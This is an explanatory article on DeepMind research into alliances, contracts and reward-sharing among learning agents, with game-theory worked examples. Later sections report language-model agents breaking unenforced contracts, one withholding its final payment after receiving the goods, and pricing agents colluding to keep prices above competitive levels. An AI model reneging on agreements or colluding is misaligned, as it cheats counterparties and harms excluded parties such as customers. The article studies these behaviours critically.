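# Thore Graepel and DeepMind's research on alliances and team formation among learning agents

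## Graepel's role and the game theory behind the experiments

Between 2020 and 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, including the computer scientist Thore Graepel, used software agents to study an old question from politics. They wanted to know whether agents that learn side by side, each pursuing only its own reward, will form coalitions, and whether those coalitions will last. A coalition here means any group of agents that act together for a shared gain. It is called a "team" when the group completes a task and an "alliance" when it competes against other players.

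Most of the evidence comes from three studies. The first examined why learning agents fail to form alliances in competitive games even when an alliance would benefit them. In the second, agents formed teams and bargained over the reward. The third studied negotiation in the board game Diplomacy, where players can agree to a deal and then break it. These studies followed earlier work, described in DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, that modelled how selfish agents become more or less cooperative depending on their environment and cognitive capacity.

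### Who did the research

Graepel co-authored the second and third studies but not the first, a 2020 paper on what it named alliance dilemmas, by Edward Hughes, Thomas Anthony, Tom Eccles, Joel Leibo, David Balduzzi and Yoram Bachrach. They were close colleagues of his, and Bachrach, Hughes and Leibo also wrote *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bachrach, Everett et al., 2020) with him. Graepel and Bachrach had worked on the subject before either joined DeepMind. In 2011, at Microsoft Research, they co-authored a study of a bargaining game named Rip-off. Both also worked on two Diplomacy papers, one from 2020 in which the agents play without talking and one from 2022 in which they negotiate.

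Graepel moved from Microsoft Research to DeepMind, where he contributed to AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go. He later led computational science and AI at Altos Labs, a company that studies how to rejuvenate cells. By October 30, 2025, he was back at Google DeepMind, leading a team on "post-AGI futures", meaning the world after AI reaches human level in all areas. This account comes from *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees* (Norman and Hammond, 2025), which announced his seat on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation. Norman and Hammond run the foundation, which funds research on cooperation involving AI systems.

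All of this still appears to be true in late 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation's website still shows the news of his appointment, beside its seminars for November 2026, and gives his title as Distinguished Research Scientist at Google DeepMind. He also co-wrote a report that Google DeepMind published in June 2026.

### What he and his co-authors have argued

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent report with Graepel's name on it. It describes four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, which it defines as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. One route is through large collectives of agents. If superintelligence arose that way, whether groups of agents keep cooperating would matter much more than it does in a board game.

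Norman and Hammond report that Graepel regards cooperative social skills among artificial agents as fundamental. He also discussed the subject with the presenter Hannah Fry in DeepMind's *Better together* (2022), a podcast episode whose topics included Diplomacy. He makes the fuller arguments in two joint papers, so those positions are shared with his co-authors.

The later of the two is a comment in *Nature* from May 2021, "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground", by Allan Dafoe, Bachrach, Gillian Hadfield, Eric Horvitz, Kate Larson and Graepel. Larson's department, the Cheriton School of Computer Science, summarised it in *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021). The six think that cooperative intelligence is unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research, so they want work aimed directly at it, including work on cooperative games.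 In his Alignment Newsletter, the DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah took the main point to be that researchers mostly build autonomous systems for settings without other agents, and should instead build systems that promote mutually beneficial joint action.

Five months earlier, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) set out a longer agenda in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. Graepel is the last of its eight authors. They name alliance politics as one of the settings AI research needs, and cite both the alliance-dilemma paper and the 2020 Diplomacy paper as examples. They argue that problems of trust and commitment arise only where interests partly conflict and partly agree. They also acknowledge that a coalition can be bad for everybody outside it. For example, bidders can rig an auction, and firms can fix prices, perhaps more easily once algorithms set them.

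### Learning agents and Nash equilibrium

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It observes its situation, acts, and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action for each observation. Over many episodes, the agent adjusts this policy to increase its total reward over time, with later rewards usually counting somewhat less than earlier ones.

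The simplest way to train several agents in one environment is to train each of them this way. These agents, called independent learners, each try to improve only their own reward and treat the others as part of the environment. No agent is rewarded for the success of the group. If an independent learner comes to keep its side of a bargain, it does so because, in its own experience, keeping it has earned more reward.

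Such a process might settle at what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Dafoe and colleagues' version, two players who cooperate get 1 each, and two who defect get 0 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the cooperator loses 0.5. Each player does better by defecting, whether the other cooperates (1.5 instead of 1) or defects (0 instead of −0.5), so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

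Some games have a good equilibrium and a bad one. In the Stag Hunt, again with the payoffs of Dafoe and colleagues, two players who hunt stag together get 1 each, a player who hunts stag alone loses 1.2, and anyone who hunts hare gets 0. It is an equilibrium for both to hunt stag, and another for both to hunt hare. A player who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt either expects −0.1 from hunting stag and 0 from hunting hare, so hare is the sensible choice. Learners that start out acting more or less at random face roughly the same odds.

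Nash equilibrium does not account for coalitions because its definition covers only changes by one player at a time. Two players can remain in a Nash equilibrium even when both would gain by changing strategies together.

### Why alliances need a third player

In a zero-sum game, the players' payoffs always add up to zero. (A game whose payoffs add up to some other fixed number is strategically the same.) With two players, u₁ + u₂ = 0, so anything that raises u₁ lowers u₂ by the same amount, and the players have no reason to cooperate. With three players, u₁ + u₂ = −u₃, so the first two can both gain if the third loses, for instance when the payoffs change from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, −2). Dafoe and colleagues write that a third player typically gives some pair a chance to cooperate, "if only against the third player".

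In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum result whatever the opponent does, and a computer can find one efficiently by linear programming if the game is small enough to write out. This is a large part of why AI researchers liked such games, which include chess, two-player poker, StarCraft and Go, the game in which AlphaGo succeeded. Adding a third player also removes this guarantee. If even one opponent changes strategy, a player using an equilibrium strategy can end up worse off, to the benefit of the remaining player.

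Dafoe and colleagues sorted papers by keyword and counted citations to estimate how lopsided the field had become. About 10 to 15 per cent of the citations that machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers made to multi-agent work went to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent for economics papers and 4 per cent for other multi-agent papers. The keyword method is a rough proxy, as they acknowledge, but the gap is wide.

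In a many-player zero-sum game, an alliance's gain exactly equals the harm to outsiders. This makes such games an awkward case for Dafoe and colleagues' hypothesis that large and widely shared improvements in the ability to cooperate tend to leave people better off overall. They base this partly on the idea that cooperation directly benefits those who cooperate, while harm to outsiders is secondary. An alliance in a zero-sum game shows that agents can cooperate, but not whether their cooperation is desirable.

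### A parliament of 49, 49 and 2

Bachrach and colleagues use cooperative game theory to study how a coalition's members will share the proceeds, which is a separate question from whether the coalition will form. The theory describes a game only by what each possible coalition could achieve, leaving out the details of who says what to whom. Their experiments are based on weighted voting games, in which each agent has a weight and a coalition wins if its total weight reaches a quota. A winning coalition has value 1 and a losing one has value 0.

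Bachrach and colleagues give the example of a parliament of 100 seats, with two parties of 49 seats and one of 2. They set the quota for governing at 50, though the more usual majority of 51 would give the same result, since even the smallest pair of parties has 51 seats. No party can govern alone, but any two can govern together. The party with 2 seats therefore has the same options as the two larger parties, and Bachrach and colleagues note that it could demand control of far more than 2 per cent of the budget.

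The Shapley value turns this observation into a number. It gives each agent its average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the agents could join:

φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ [v(Sᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Sᵢ)]

Here v is the value of a coalition, Sᵢ is the set of agents that joined before agent i, and the sum runs over all n! orders. Three parties can join in six orders. In each order, only the second party adds value, because it turns a losing group into a winning one. Each party comes second in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of 2/6, or one third.

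The Shapley value's claim to fairness is based on a theorem that it is the only rule meeting four conditions. It divides the whole reward, gives interchangeable players equal shares, gives nothing to a player who never adds anything, and, when two games are added together, gives each player the sum of its shares in the two games. These shares need not match the division of power in any particular government. Suppose that every pair of parties is equally likely to form a government and that partners split power evenly. Each party then governs two times in three and holds half the power each time, so its average share is again one third, even though no single government divides power among all three parties.

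The core captures a different property, stability. It is the set of divisions that no group of agents could improve on by leaving together. In the parliament, any two parties can win the whole prize of 1, so a division is in the core only if every pair receives at least 1. If parties A, B and C receive shares a, b and c, the conditions are a + b ≥ 1, a + c ≥ 1 and b + c ≥ 1. Adding them gives 2(a + b + c) ≥ 3, so the shares must total at least 1.5. The core is empty because only 1 is available.

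This means that someone can always make a better offer. Say A and C agree to govern and split the prize evenly. B, left with nothing, offers C 0.6 and keeps 0.4. Now A has nothing and offers B an even split, which B prefers to 0.4. That leaves C with nothing, and C can make a new offer in turn. An equal three-way split is also unstable, because any two parties could drop the third and take half each.

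A winner-takes-all coalition game has a non-empty core if and only if some player belongs to every winning coalition. If there is no such player, then for any given player, some coalition wins without it. That coalition must receive the full 1, which leaves nothing for the player. This is true of every player, so nobody gets anything, which contradicts the requirement that the shares add up to 1. Conversely, if one player does belong to every winning coalition, giving that player everything is stable, since no group can win without it.

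If one seat moves so that the parties have 50, 48 and 2 seats, with a quota of 51, the two smaller parties cannot govern together, and every winning coalition includes the largest party. The Shapley value, the fair division, gives the largest party two thirds and the others one sixth each. This division is unstable, because the only division in the core gives the largest party everything, which looks grossly unfair. In the original parliament, a fair division existed but no stable one did. When learning agents end up near the Shapley value, that is evidence about how they share, but little evidence about whether the coalition would survive a better offer.

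### Binding and non-binding agreements

A contract is an agreement between agents about their future actions. It is binding if the environment enforces it, and non-binding if agents can break it. Bachrach and colleagues chose binding contracts. Once a team agrees, the game ends and its members receive the agreed shares, so Party B's offer of 0.6 would come too late. An empty core can still make the bargaining unstable before a team agrees.

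In Diplomacy, by contrast, agreements are not binding. DeepMind (2022) calls such communication "cheap talk", a term from game theory. An agent that agrees to a contract and then breaks it is a deviator, and only the prospect of how the other players will respond can deter it.

Dafoe and colleagues describe a range of commitment devices between full enforcement and mere talk. Some remove the option of backing out, as an army does when it burns its boats. Others keep the option but discourage it with a penalty or a damaged reputation. Commitments can also be conditional, which matters in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When one player credibly promises to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other player earns 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. An unconditional promise would encourage the other player to defect and earn 1.5.

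## Why learning agents fail to form alliances and how contracts change that

Two players who would both gain from an alliance may still fail to form one, because each must act without knowing whether the other will keep the deal. In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) precisely defined this problem and showed that independent learners fail to overcome it. When the agents could sign contracts, they formed alliances.

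### Greed, fear and the stubborn player

Suppose two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets R, and if both defect, each gets P. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The game is a social dilemma if R > P and R > S, and if at least one of two temptations to defect is present:

- Greed (T > R): a player does better by exploiting a cooperator than by cooperating with it.
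- Fear (P > S): a player does better when both defect than when it alone cooperates.

The Prisoner's Dilemma has both greed and fear. The Stag Hunt has only fear, since a player who hunts stag alone does poorly, but nobody gains by abandoning a partner who is hunting stag. A social dilemma is strict if 2R > T + S, meaning two players earn more by always cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other.

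To extend this to a three-player game, Hughes and colleagues fix the policy of one player, whom they call "stubborn", and examine the remaining game between the other two. If that smaller game is a social dilemma, the original game contains an alliance dilemma. The stubborn player can benefit without any skill, just by keeping to its policy while the other two fail to cooperate.

### Odd One Out and Matching

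In both games, three players choose 0 or 1 at the same time and share a total payoff of 1. If all three choose the same number, each gets 1/3. If one player chooses differently from the other two, that player gets the whole payoff in Odd One Out but nothing in Matching, where the other two get 1/2 each.

If the stubborn player always chooses 0, the other two face these payoffs:

| | Odd One Out | Matching |
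|---|---|---|
| To cooperate is to choose | 0 | 1 |
| R (both cooperate) | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| T (defect against a cooperator) | 1 | 1/2 |
| S (cooperate with a defector) | 0 | 0 |
| P (both defect) | 0 | 1/3 |

Odd One Out is a dilemma of greed. If each ally matches the stubborn player with probability m, their expected joint payoff is (2/3)m² + 2m(1 − m). This peaks at m = 3/4, where the pair earns 3/4, or 3/8 each. They could average 1/2 each by taking turns to be the odd one out, but that requires coordination. When one ally matches with probability m, the other earns m/3 by matching and m by not matching, so it always gains by matching less. Both learners follow this incentive until neither ever matches. The stubborn player is then the odd one out every time, and the allies earn 0.

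Matching is a dilemma of fear. If the partner cooperates with probability m, cooperating earns m/2, while copying the stubborn player earns m/2 + (1 − m)/3. Copying is therefore better unless the partner is certain to cooperate. In the Stag Hunt with the payoffs given earlier, a player should cooperate once it thinks its partner is more than about 55 per cent likely to cooperate, but in Matching even 99 per cent is too low, so the learners end up with 1/3 each instead of 1/2.

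These payoffs follow from the rules as Hughes and colleagues state them in words. Their main text also describes each game by p, the payoff to a player who alone chooses 1, and q, the payoff to a player who alone chooses 0. The values given there (p = 1 and q = 0 for Odd One Out, the reverse for Matching) do not fit the paper's payoff table. They should be p = q = 1 for Odd One Out, as in the appendix, and p = q = 0 for Matching.

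To find out how common alliance dilemmas are, the researchers sampled 1,000 games with random values of p and q. For each game, they tried 11 policies for the stubborn player, from always choosing 0 to always choosing 1. They report that 54 per cent of the games contained an alliance dilemma, and that 12 per cent "of these" were strict.

Both numbers can be checked against the payoff table. If p and q are both above 1/3, being the odd one out gives a higher payoff than an equal share, and the game contains a non-strict dilemma. If both are below 1/3, the dilemma is strict. If one is above and the other below, there is no dilemma. For values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, dilemmas should occur in 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9 of games, or about 56 per cent, which agrees well with the sample. Strict dilemmas should make up 1/9 of all games, or about 11 per cent, but 20 per cent of the games with dilemmas,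 so the reported 12 per cent looks like a share of all 1,000 games.

A game counted towards the 54 per cent if any of the 11 policies produced a dilemma. The figure therefore measures how often a stubborn player could create a dilemma, not how often one would arise in play. Predictable stubborn players created more dilemmas than players who mixed their choices.

### The Gifting game

The next game, Gifting, is also small but is played over a series of turns. Three players start with five chips each, all of their own colour. On each turn, a player takes one of its own chips and either gives it to another player or discards it. After 15 turns, nobody has any chips of their own colour left, and whoever has received the most chips wins a prize of 1. Players who tie share the prize.

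If everyone discards everything, all three finish with no chips and get 1/3 each. This is an equilibrium, since a gift only helps a rival. But if two players give each other a chip and the third gets nothing, those two draw and earn 1/2 each. A player who accepts a chip and gives none back can win the whole prize and leave its partner with 0, so both greed and fear discourage gifting.

Hughes and colleagues trained three independent learners on the game ten times, each from a different random starting point. The agents behaved differently at first, but they were soon discarding nearly everything they held and finishing in three-way draws. The researchers then replaced one learner with a simple program that copied one of the other two, so it returned every gift from that learner. The copied learner learned to give, and the pair shared the prize.

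The agents could thus learn to trade, but they lacked a partner who already reciprocated, because all three started from scratch. The result comes from one family of learning methods in very simple games. Gemp, Anthony and colleagues (2022) confined the claim to "simple models of economic competition" when they summarised their DeepMind team's work in *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments*.

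### Binding contracts

The remedy that Hughes and colleagues tried is a contract channel, which runs alongside the game:

1. At every step, each agent either makes an offer or makes none. An offer names a partner, an action that the partner should take, and an action that the agent promises to take in return.
2. If two agents propose the same deal to each other, they have a contract.
3. The environment enforces the contract by blocking every other action, so both agents do what they promised.
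4. At the next step, the agents can see which offers everyone made.

One neural network has separate outputs for moves and contract offers. Both are trained only on the game's reward, with no bonus for signing a contract.

Contracts should work because once two agents have agreed to exchange chips, neither can exploit the other, so greed and fear no longer matter. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that such agreements "trivialize trust", but the agents still had to discover which contracts were worth signing and with whom.

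In one experiment, two agents could sign contracts and a third could not. The two signers consistently drew with each other and shut out the third. In another experiment, where all three could sign, gifts and contracts became more frequent, but rewards fluctuated throughout training as the agents competed for partners. This resembles the parliament of 49, 49 and 2 seats, where any two parties can win and no pair has an advantage. In Gifting, however, allies who draw always split the prize evenly, so an excluded player can match an existing partner's offer but cannot offer a larger share.

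Across 50 games played after training, agents that signed more contracts also collected more chips. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a contract to exchange gifts delivers a chip by design. Hughes and colleagues compare the flow of chips, which is zero when everybody discards and rises when agents trade, to gross domestic product. They advise taking the comparison with "a large grain of salt", since the model is a toy. A more specific problem is that the prize is always 1, so trading more chips does not make the group as a whole richer.

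### Contracts backed by a penalty

Hughes and colleagues call blocking an agent's other actions "heavy-handed and invasive". Their second design instead copies human legal systems, which mostly leave people free to break a contract and then penalise them for it. An agent that signs has six steps to take the promised action and loses 1 if it doesn't. An agent that cheats to win the whole prize of 1 would therefore end up with 0, compared with 1/2 for an honest draw.

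The penalty makes training harder because an agent can avoid it by never signing a contract, as well as by keeping the ones it signs. Early on, agents act more or less at random and break most of their contracts, so they learn that contracts are bad for them. By the time they can play well enough to keep a contract, they have stopped offering them.

The researchers got around this by pushing the agents into contracts during training. At each step, the mechanism picked two agents who were free to sign, chose a contract at random, and made each propose it with a probability of at least one half. They removed this pressure when they measured the results.

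The agents first signed contracts in which both sides promised not to give. Later they discovered contracts to exchange gifts, then competed to form two-player alliances. They had done the same with binding contracts, but now they gave fewer gifts. Hughes and colleagues think this is because agents sometimes broke their contracts, which left some of the old greed and fear in place.

In both designs, enforcement comes from outside the group of agents. The agents did not invent the contract channel, detect breaches or give up reward to punish them, so the experiments don't show how a group of agents would come to have such an institution. Hughes and colleagues list this as an open question and would like to see contracts emerge without an imposed enforcer. They also point out that their contracts involve only two agents at a time, while the number of possible alliances grows exponentially with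 the number of players. In a larger world, contracts on single actions would probably be too fine-grained, so they suggest contracts about broader features of the situation, or a central agent to which allies could hand over their decisions.

### Contracts that move rewards

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell object in *Get It in Writing* (2022) that binding contracts of this kind work only when every signatory gains from the promised actions themselves. Their example is Cleanup, a game in which agents eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river. Cleaning brings no reward, so no agent would commit to cleaning while another eats.

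Their contracts transfer reward between agents without restricting how they act. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection −2, while a lone defector gets 0 and its victim −3. Suppose the players sign a contract under which a defector pays a cooperator 1.5. When only one defects, both now get −1.5. Each player then does better by cooperating, getting −1 instead of −1.5 if the other cooperates and −1.5 instead of −2 if the other defects. Both have reason to sign, because without the contract they would both defect and get −2.

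Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if the range of possible contracts is wide enough and everyone can observe the whole game, self-interested play leads to the highest possible total reward. Their equilibrium is stricter than Nash's, since it also rules out threats a player would not carry out. In the proof, one agent proposes the contract and captures the entire gain, leaving the others no better off than if they had refused. If several agents can make proposals, the guarantee fails. The theorem also has no bearing on which alliances form in Gifting, where the total reward is 1 whatever anyone does.

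In experiments with two, four and eight agents, standard training with these contracts worked well in simple games but poorly in harder ones, such as Cleanup with more agents. Christoffersen and colleagues got better results by first training the agents under randomly chosen contracts, so that they learned what each contract was worth, and then letting them propose and accept contracts. Agents in the earlier study by Hughes and colleagues had also needed experience with contracts before they could judge whether to sign one.

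### Language models that sign contracts

Language models still seem to need enforced contracts, even though they do not start from random play and can read what a contract means. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas and told each to maximise its own points. The models averaged 0.07 on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. In another condition, every player could propose a contract of payments tied to actions. The players voted on the proposals and played under the winning contract if all of them accepted it. The average rose to 0.80.

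That was the best result among the mechanisms they compared. Handing decisions to a trusted mediator gave 0.70, and repeating the game with the same partner gave 0.59. The advantage largely disappeared when Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which better-scoring models became more common, because all three mechanisms then came close to 1. Contracts may therefore be most useful when some of the players are poor strategists.

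In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of identical models cross a board by paying with coloured chips, which they often had to get from each other. Without contracts, the players broke 32 per cent of their promises to pay for a partner's move, though the rate ranged from 1 per cent for one model to 94 per cent for another. Contracts carried out by a program raised the average joint reward from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum.

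On boards where only one player could reach the goal alone, the weaker player's reward rose by 68 per cent and the stronger player's did not change significantly. On boards where each player needed the other, automatic contracts raised the share of games in which both reached the goal from 61 per cent without a contract to 79 per cent. Contracts left in ordinary language, with another model judging what they covered, lowered it to 46 per cent. Wyse and colleagues found that the models playing the game relied too heavily on the written agreement and stopped making the extra trades they needed.

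More recent models do not reliably keep contracts when nothing enforces them. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol act as customers and suppliers, and told them to maximise their own gain. Against partners who complied for as long as the model did, the models broke the contract first in 16 to 90 per cent of games, depending on the model and its role. The rate was highest for GPT-5.6 Sol as a customer, which typically withheld the last payment after receiving all the goods. Making the contracts easier to fulfil did not lower the rate. Telling the models not to defect, or that they would deal with the same partner again, cut it sharply but reduced their profit.

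### The excluded player

These language-model experiments involve either two players or contracts that every player must accept. None tests an alliance against a third party, which is what made Gifting interesting. When two players in Gifting move from a three-way draw to an alliance, each gains 1/6 and the excluded player loses its whole 1/3. To the excluded player, the contract channel is a tool for collusion, whether or not the agents intend harm.

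Learning agents can collude without a contract. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), three pricing agents built on language models kept prices 36 per cent above the competitive level when they took future profits into account. The increase was 11 per cent with four such agents and 3 per cent with five. Pairing language models with a simpler kind of learning agent, which could not interpret their pricing patterns, ended the collusion. An enforceable contract would presumably make collusion more stable, because the parties would no longer have to infer each other's intentions from prices. Tewolde and colleagues warn that mechanisms for cooperation can also serve collusion, and recommend caution in using their own results.

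One safeguard is to let every agent in the game veto a contract, as Christoffersen and colleagues' rules do. The third player in Gifting would veto an alliance against it, since its payoff would otherwise drop from 1/3 to 0. But a veto doesn't protect people outside the game, such as the customers of a price-fixing cartel.

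## How agents learn to form teams and split the reward

Allies in Gifting did not have to negotiate their shares, because a draw always split the prize evenly. Most partners also have to agree on how to divide the reward, and if an agent asks for too much, the others may form a team without it. Bachrach and Graepel first studied this kind of bargaining in people.

### Rip-off

In *Rip-off*, Bachrach, Kohli and Graepel (2011) had 20 volunteers play a weighted voting game for money in four groups of five. Each player had a weight below 1 and needed partners to bring the team's total to at least 1. Players chose a team number and typed in the share of £1 they wanted. They could change their share at any time and could switch to any team whose total weight was still below 1. Everyone started alone, demanding the whole pound. The game ended when a team had enough weight and its members' demands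 added up to no more than £1. Those members got what they had asked for, and everyone else got nothing.

Each group played for 90 minutes on boards with nine different sets of weights, which the researchers assigned to the players at random. For each weight on each board, the researchers compared its fraction of the total winnings with its fair share, the Shapley value, and found a correlation of 95 per cent. The deals showed some human biases, but over many games a player's bargaining position predicted their winnings well.

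### Team Patches and Propose-Accept

Nine years later, Bachrach and colleagues used independent learners as the players. Their Team Patches game is much like Rip-off, except that agents choose a team by walking across a 15 × 15 grid to one of several coloured patches. All the agents on a patch count as a team. Each agent also demands a share of the reward. The game ends when the agents on some patch have enough weight and their demands add up to no more than the reward. If that doesn't happen within 100 steps, nobody gets anything.

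Suppose five agents have weights of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the quota is 15 and the reward is 7. If the agents with weights 7 and 8 stand on one patch and demand 3 and 4, they win the reward. The agents with weights 6 and 9 on another patch also have enough weight, but if they demand 4 each, they have no deal because their demands add up to more than 7.

In each round of Propose-Accept, which has no map, a randomly chosen agent proposes a winning team and a division of the reward in whole units. If all the other members accept, each member of the team receives the proposed share and the game ends. If anyone declines, a new round starts with a fixed probability. Otherwise, the game ends and everyone gets nothing.

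Both games had five agents and a quota of 15. The researchers drew the weights from a bell curve with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, so on most boards any three agents could win and no two could. They discarded these boards, on which all five agents have equal power. The agents trained together for 500,000 games on 150 boards, and the researchers tested them on 50 new ones.

### Learners against hand-written bots

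Bachrach and colleagues wrote two simple bots to judge how well the learners bargained in Propose-Accept. The weight-proportional bot picks a random winning team that includes itself and proposes a split in proportion to the members' weights. When it receives an offer, it compares the offer with a weight-proportional split, and the better the offer, the more likely it is to accept. The Shapley-proportional bot does the same with Shapley values instead of weights.

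The researchers put a bot in a group with four learners and compared its share of the reward with that of a learner in the same seat of an all-learner group. The learner averaged 0.203 of the reward, while the weight-proportional bot averaged 0.178 and the Shapley-proportional bot averaged 0.185.

The first figure is higher than should be possible, because five agents sharing one reward can average at most 0.2 over all the seats, and less if they sometimes fail to agree. Bachrach and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. If the true figure is 0.2, the learners' lead shrinks from 0.025 to 0.022 over the first bot and from 0.018 to 0.015 over the second, but the ranking stays the same.

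The bots were also fairly weak opponents. They rejected half of the offers that exactly matched the share they calculated as fair, and each refusal risked ending the game with nothing. The four learners had trained alongside the bot and could adapt to its fixed strategy. When the researchers trained learners with the weight-proportional bot and then swapped in the Shapley-proportional one, the Shapley-proportional bot's share rose slightly, to 0.188. Bachrach and colleagues conclude only that the learners negotiate sensibly, and acknowledge that a well-crafted bot might beat them.

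### How close the shares came to the Shapley value

To compare the results with theory, the researchers used 20 boards and averaged each agent's winnings over many games. Their plots show that in both Propose-Accept and Team Patches, most agents earned close to their Shapley value. The exceptions came on boards with very unequal power, where strong agents earned more than weak ones, but by less than the Shapley value predicts. The researchers give no correlation coefficient to compare with the 95 per cent from Rip-off.

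Those unequal boards are the most informative, because when all five agents have similar power, each has a Shapley value near 0.2, and a rule that ignored the weights and gave every agent a fifth would look accurate. The match improved when the researchers included equal-power boards again, but one would expect the same improvement from that rule.

Bachrach and colleagues ran two tests to find out why the agents departed from the theory. The first checked whether a neural network of this size could work out the Shapley value, which is hard to compute. They trained an even smaller network on boards labelled with the correct values, and it predicted the values well on new boards. In the second, they showed the negotiating agents everyone's Shapley values during play. The agents still divided the reward more equally than the theory predicts, so misjudging their own strength was not the cause.

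The researchers suggest that the agents either failed to find strong strategies for this form of bargaining or settled on different ones because their partners kept changing. The rules of Propose-Accept may also contribute, because proposing is valuable and every agent is equally likely to make the next proposal, whatever its weight.

An agent's physical position also affected its share of the reward. In a version of Team Patches with two patches, the researchers started the heaviest agent between 0 and 10 squares from the nearest patch and kept the others close. The heaviest agent's share dropped significantly as its starting point moved away, because the weaker agents had time to agree without it. The Shapley value can't account for this, since it depends only on which teams could win.

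### Working back from the last round

Propose-Accept becomes easier to analyse if everyone knows how many rounds there will be. Bachrach and colleagues work through a game with weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, a quota of 1 and a reward of 20 units. The smallest winning teams are the two heavy agents with one light agent, or one heavy agent with all three light ones. (The sample board in the Rip-off paper, with light weights of 0.25, has exactly the same winning teams.)

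In the last round, an agent that refuses gets nothing, so every agent will accept 1 unit. The proposer keeps the most by choosing a team with two partners. Whatever its weight, it gives them 2 units in total and keeps 18.

The heavy agents still do slightly better, because they receive more invitations. A light proposer always picks both heavy agents, while a heavy proposer picks the other heavy agent and one of the three light ones. Before the game chooses a proposer, the expected payoffs are:

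- heavy agent: (1/5) × 18 + (4/5) × 1 = 4.4 units, or 0.22 of the reward
- light agent: (1/5) × 18 + (2/5) × (1/3) × 1 ≈ 3.73 units, or 0.187 of the reward

This is much more equal than the Shapley values, which are 0.3 and 0.133.

One round earlier, an agent accepts only an offer above its expected payoff from the last round. Bachrach and colleagues set the threshold 1 unit above that payoff, at 5.4 for a heavy agent and 4.73 for a light one. Repeating this step gives the equilibrium for longer games. For ten rounds, they report shares of 0.315 and 0.124, which are close to the Shapley values.

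However, their formula gives those shares for nine rounds. With exactly ten, the shares are almost equal:

| Number of rounds | Each heavy agent | Each light agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.220 | 0.187 |
| 2 | 0.315 | 0.124 |
| 3 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| 4 | 0.304 | 0.131 |
| 5 | 0.376 | 0.083 |
| 9 | 0.315 | 0.124 |
| 10 | 0.205 | 0.197 |
| Shapley value | 0.300 | 0.133 |

The shares swing because proposers must offer more to an agent in a strong position. In the three-round game, a heavy agent that refuses the first offer can expect 0.315 of the reward from the remaining two rounds. Proposers therefore avoid teams with two heavy agents and instead combine one heavy agent with all three light ones. Each heavy agent then risks being left out, so it expects less from the game as a whole. If another round were added before these three, a heavy agent would again accept a smaller share in that opening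 round.

The close match in this example is therefore partly due to the number of rounds. Bachrach and colleagues point out that the equilibrium depends on this number, though they also found a strong correlation with the Shapley value across their boards. The learners played games with a random number of rounds, which may smooth out the swings.

### Would the teams survive a better offer?

Neither game shows whether a team would hold if agents could make further offers, because the first agreement is final. For example, a heavy agent proposing in the last round might keep 18 units and give 1 each to the other heavy agent and a light one. The four agents other than the proposer would get 2 units between them, but their combined weight is exactly 1, so they could win all 20 without it. If the rules allowed one more offer, this team would probably break up.

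No division of the reward would prevent such offers in this game. As in the parliament of 49, 49 and 2, the core is empty because no agent belongs to every winning team. *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (2009) calls an agent that does so a "veto agent". A board used by Bachrach and colleagues would have one only if the other four agents' weights totalled less than 15, and four weights total 24 on average. They do not calculate how often this happens, but their weights imply that the core is empty on almost every board. Even with the wider spread that they report for the boards they kept, a standard deviation of 1.65, roughly 2 boards in 100 at most would have a veto agent.

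When the core is empty, game theorists can still look for the least core, the division that minimises the largest gain any group could make by leaving. In the five-agent example, it gives each heavy agent 2/7 of the reward and each light agent 1/7, and some group could still gain 2/7 by leaving. Under the Shapley value the largest such gain is 0.3, only slightly more. But these figures assume that all five agents receive a share. In the deal where the proposer keeps 18 units, the other four could gain 0.9 of the reward. Average winnings can be close to the Shapley value even when many deals are like that one.

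A neural network can learn to recommend divisions of either kind. In *Neural Payoff Machines* (2022), Cornelisse, Rood, Bachrach and colleagues trained networks on thousands of weighted voting games with known solutions. On new games, networks built for a fixed number of players had an average error per player of 0.018 for the Shapley value and 0.030 for the least-core share. They did worst near points where a small change in the quota alters which teams can win. Errors there matter because bargaining power shifts abruptly, as it did when one seat moved in the parliament. The networks only propose a division, which the players are free to reject.

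Fairness and stability conflict less when each extra partner adds something. *Fair Collaborative Vehicle Routing* (Mak, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applies learned bargaining to three haulage companies that can save money by delivering each other's parcels. In one example, all three together save 0.88, companies 1 and 2 save 0.76 without the third, and the other pairs save 0.24 and 0.01. An equal split gives each company 0.29, so companies 1 and 2 would do better to leave and take 0.38 each. The Shapley values are about 0.46, 0.34 and 0.08, which gives companies 1 and 2 a total of 0.80, and no pair can do better alone.

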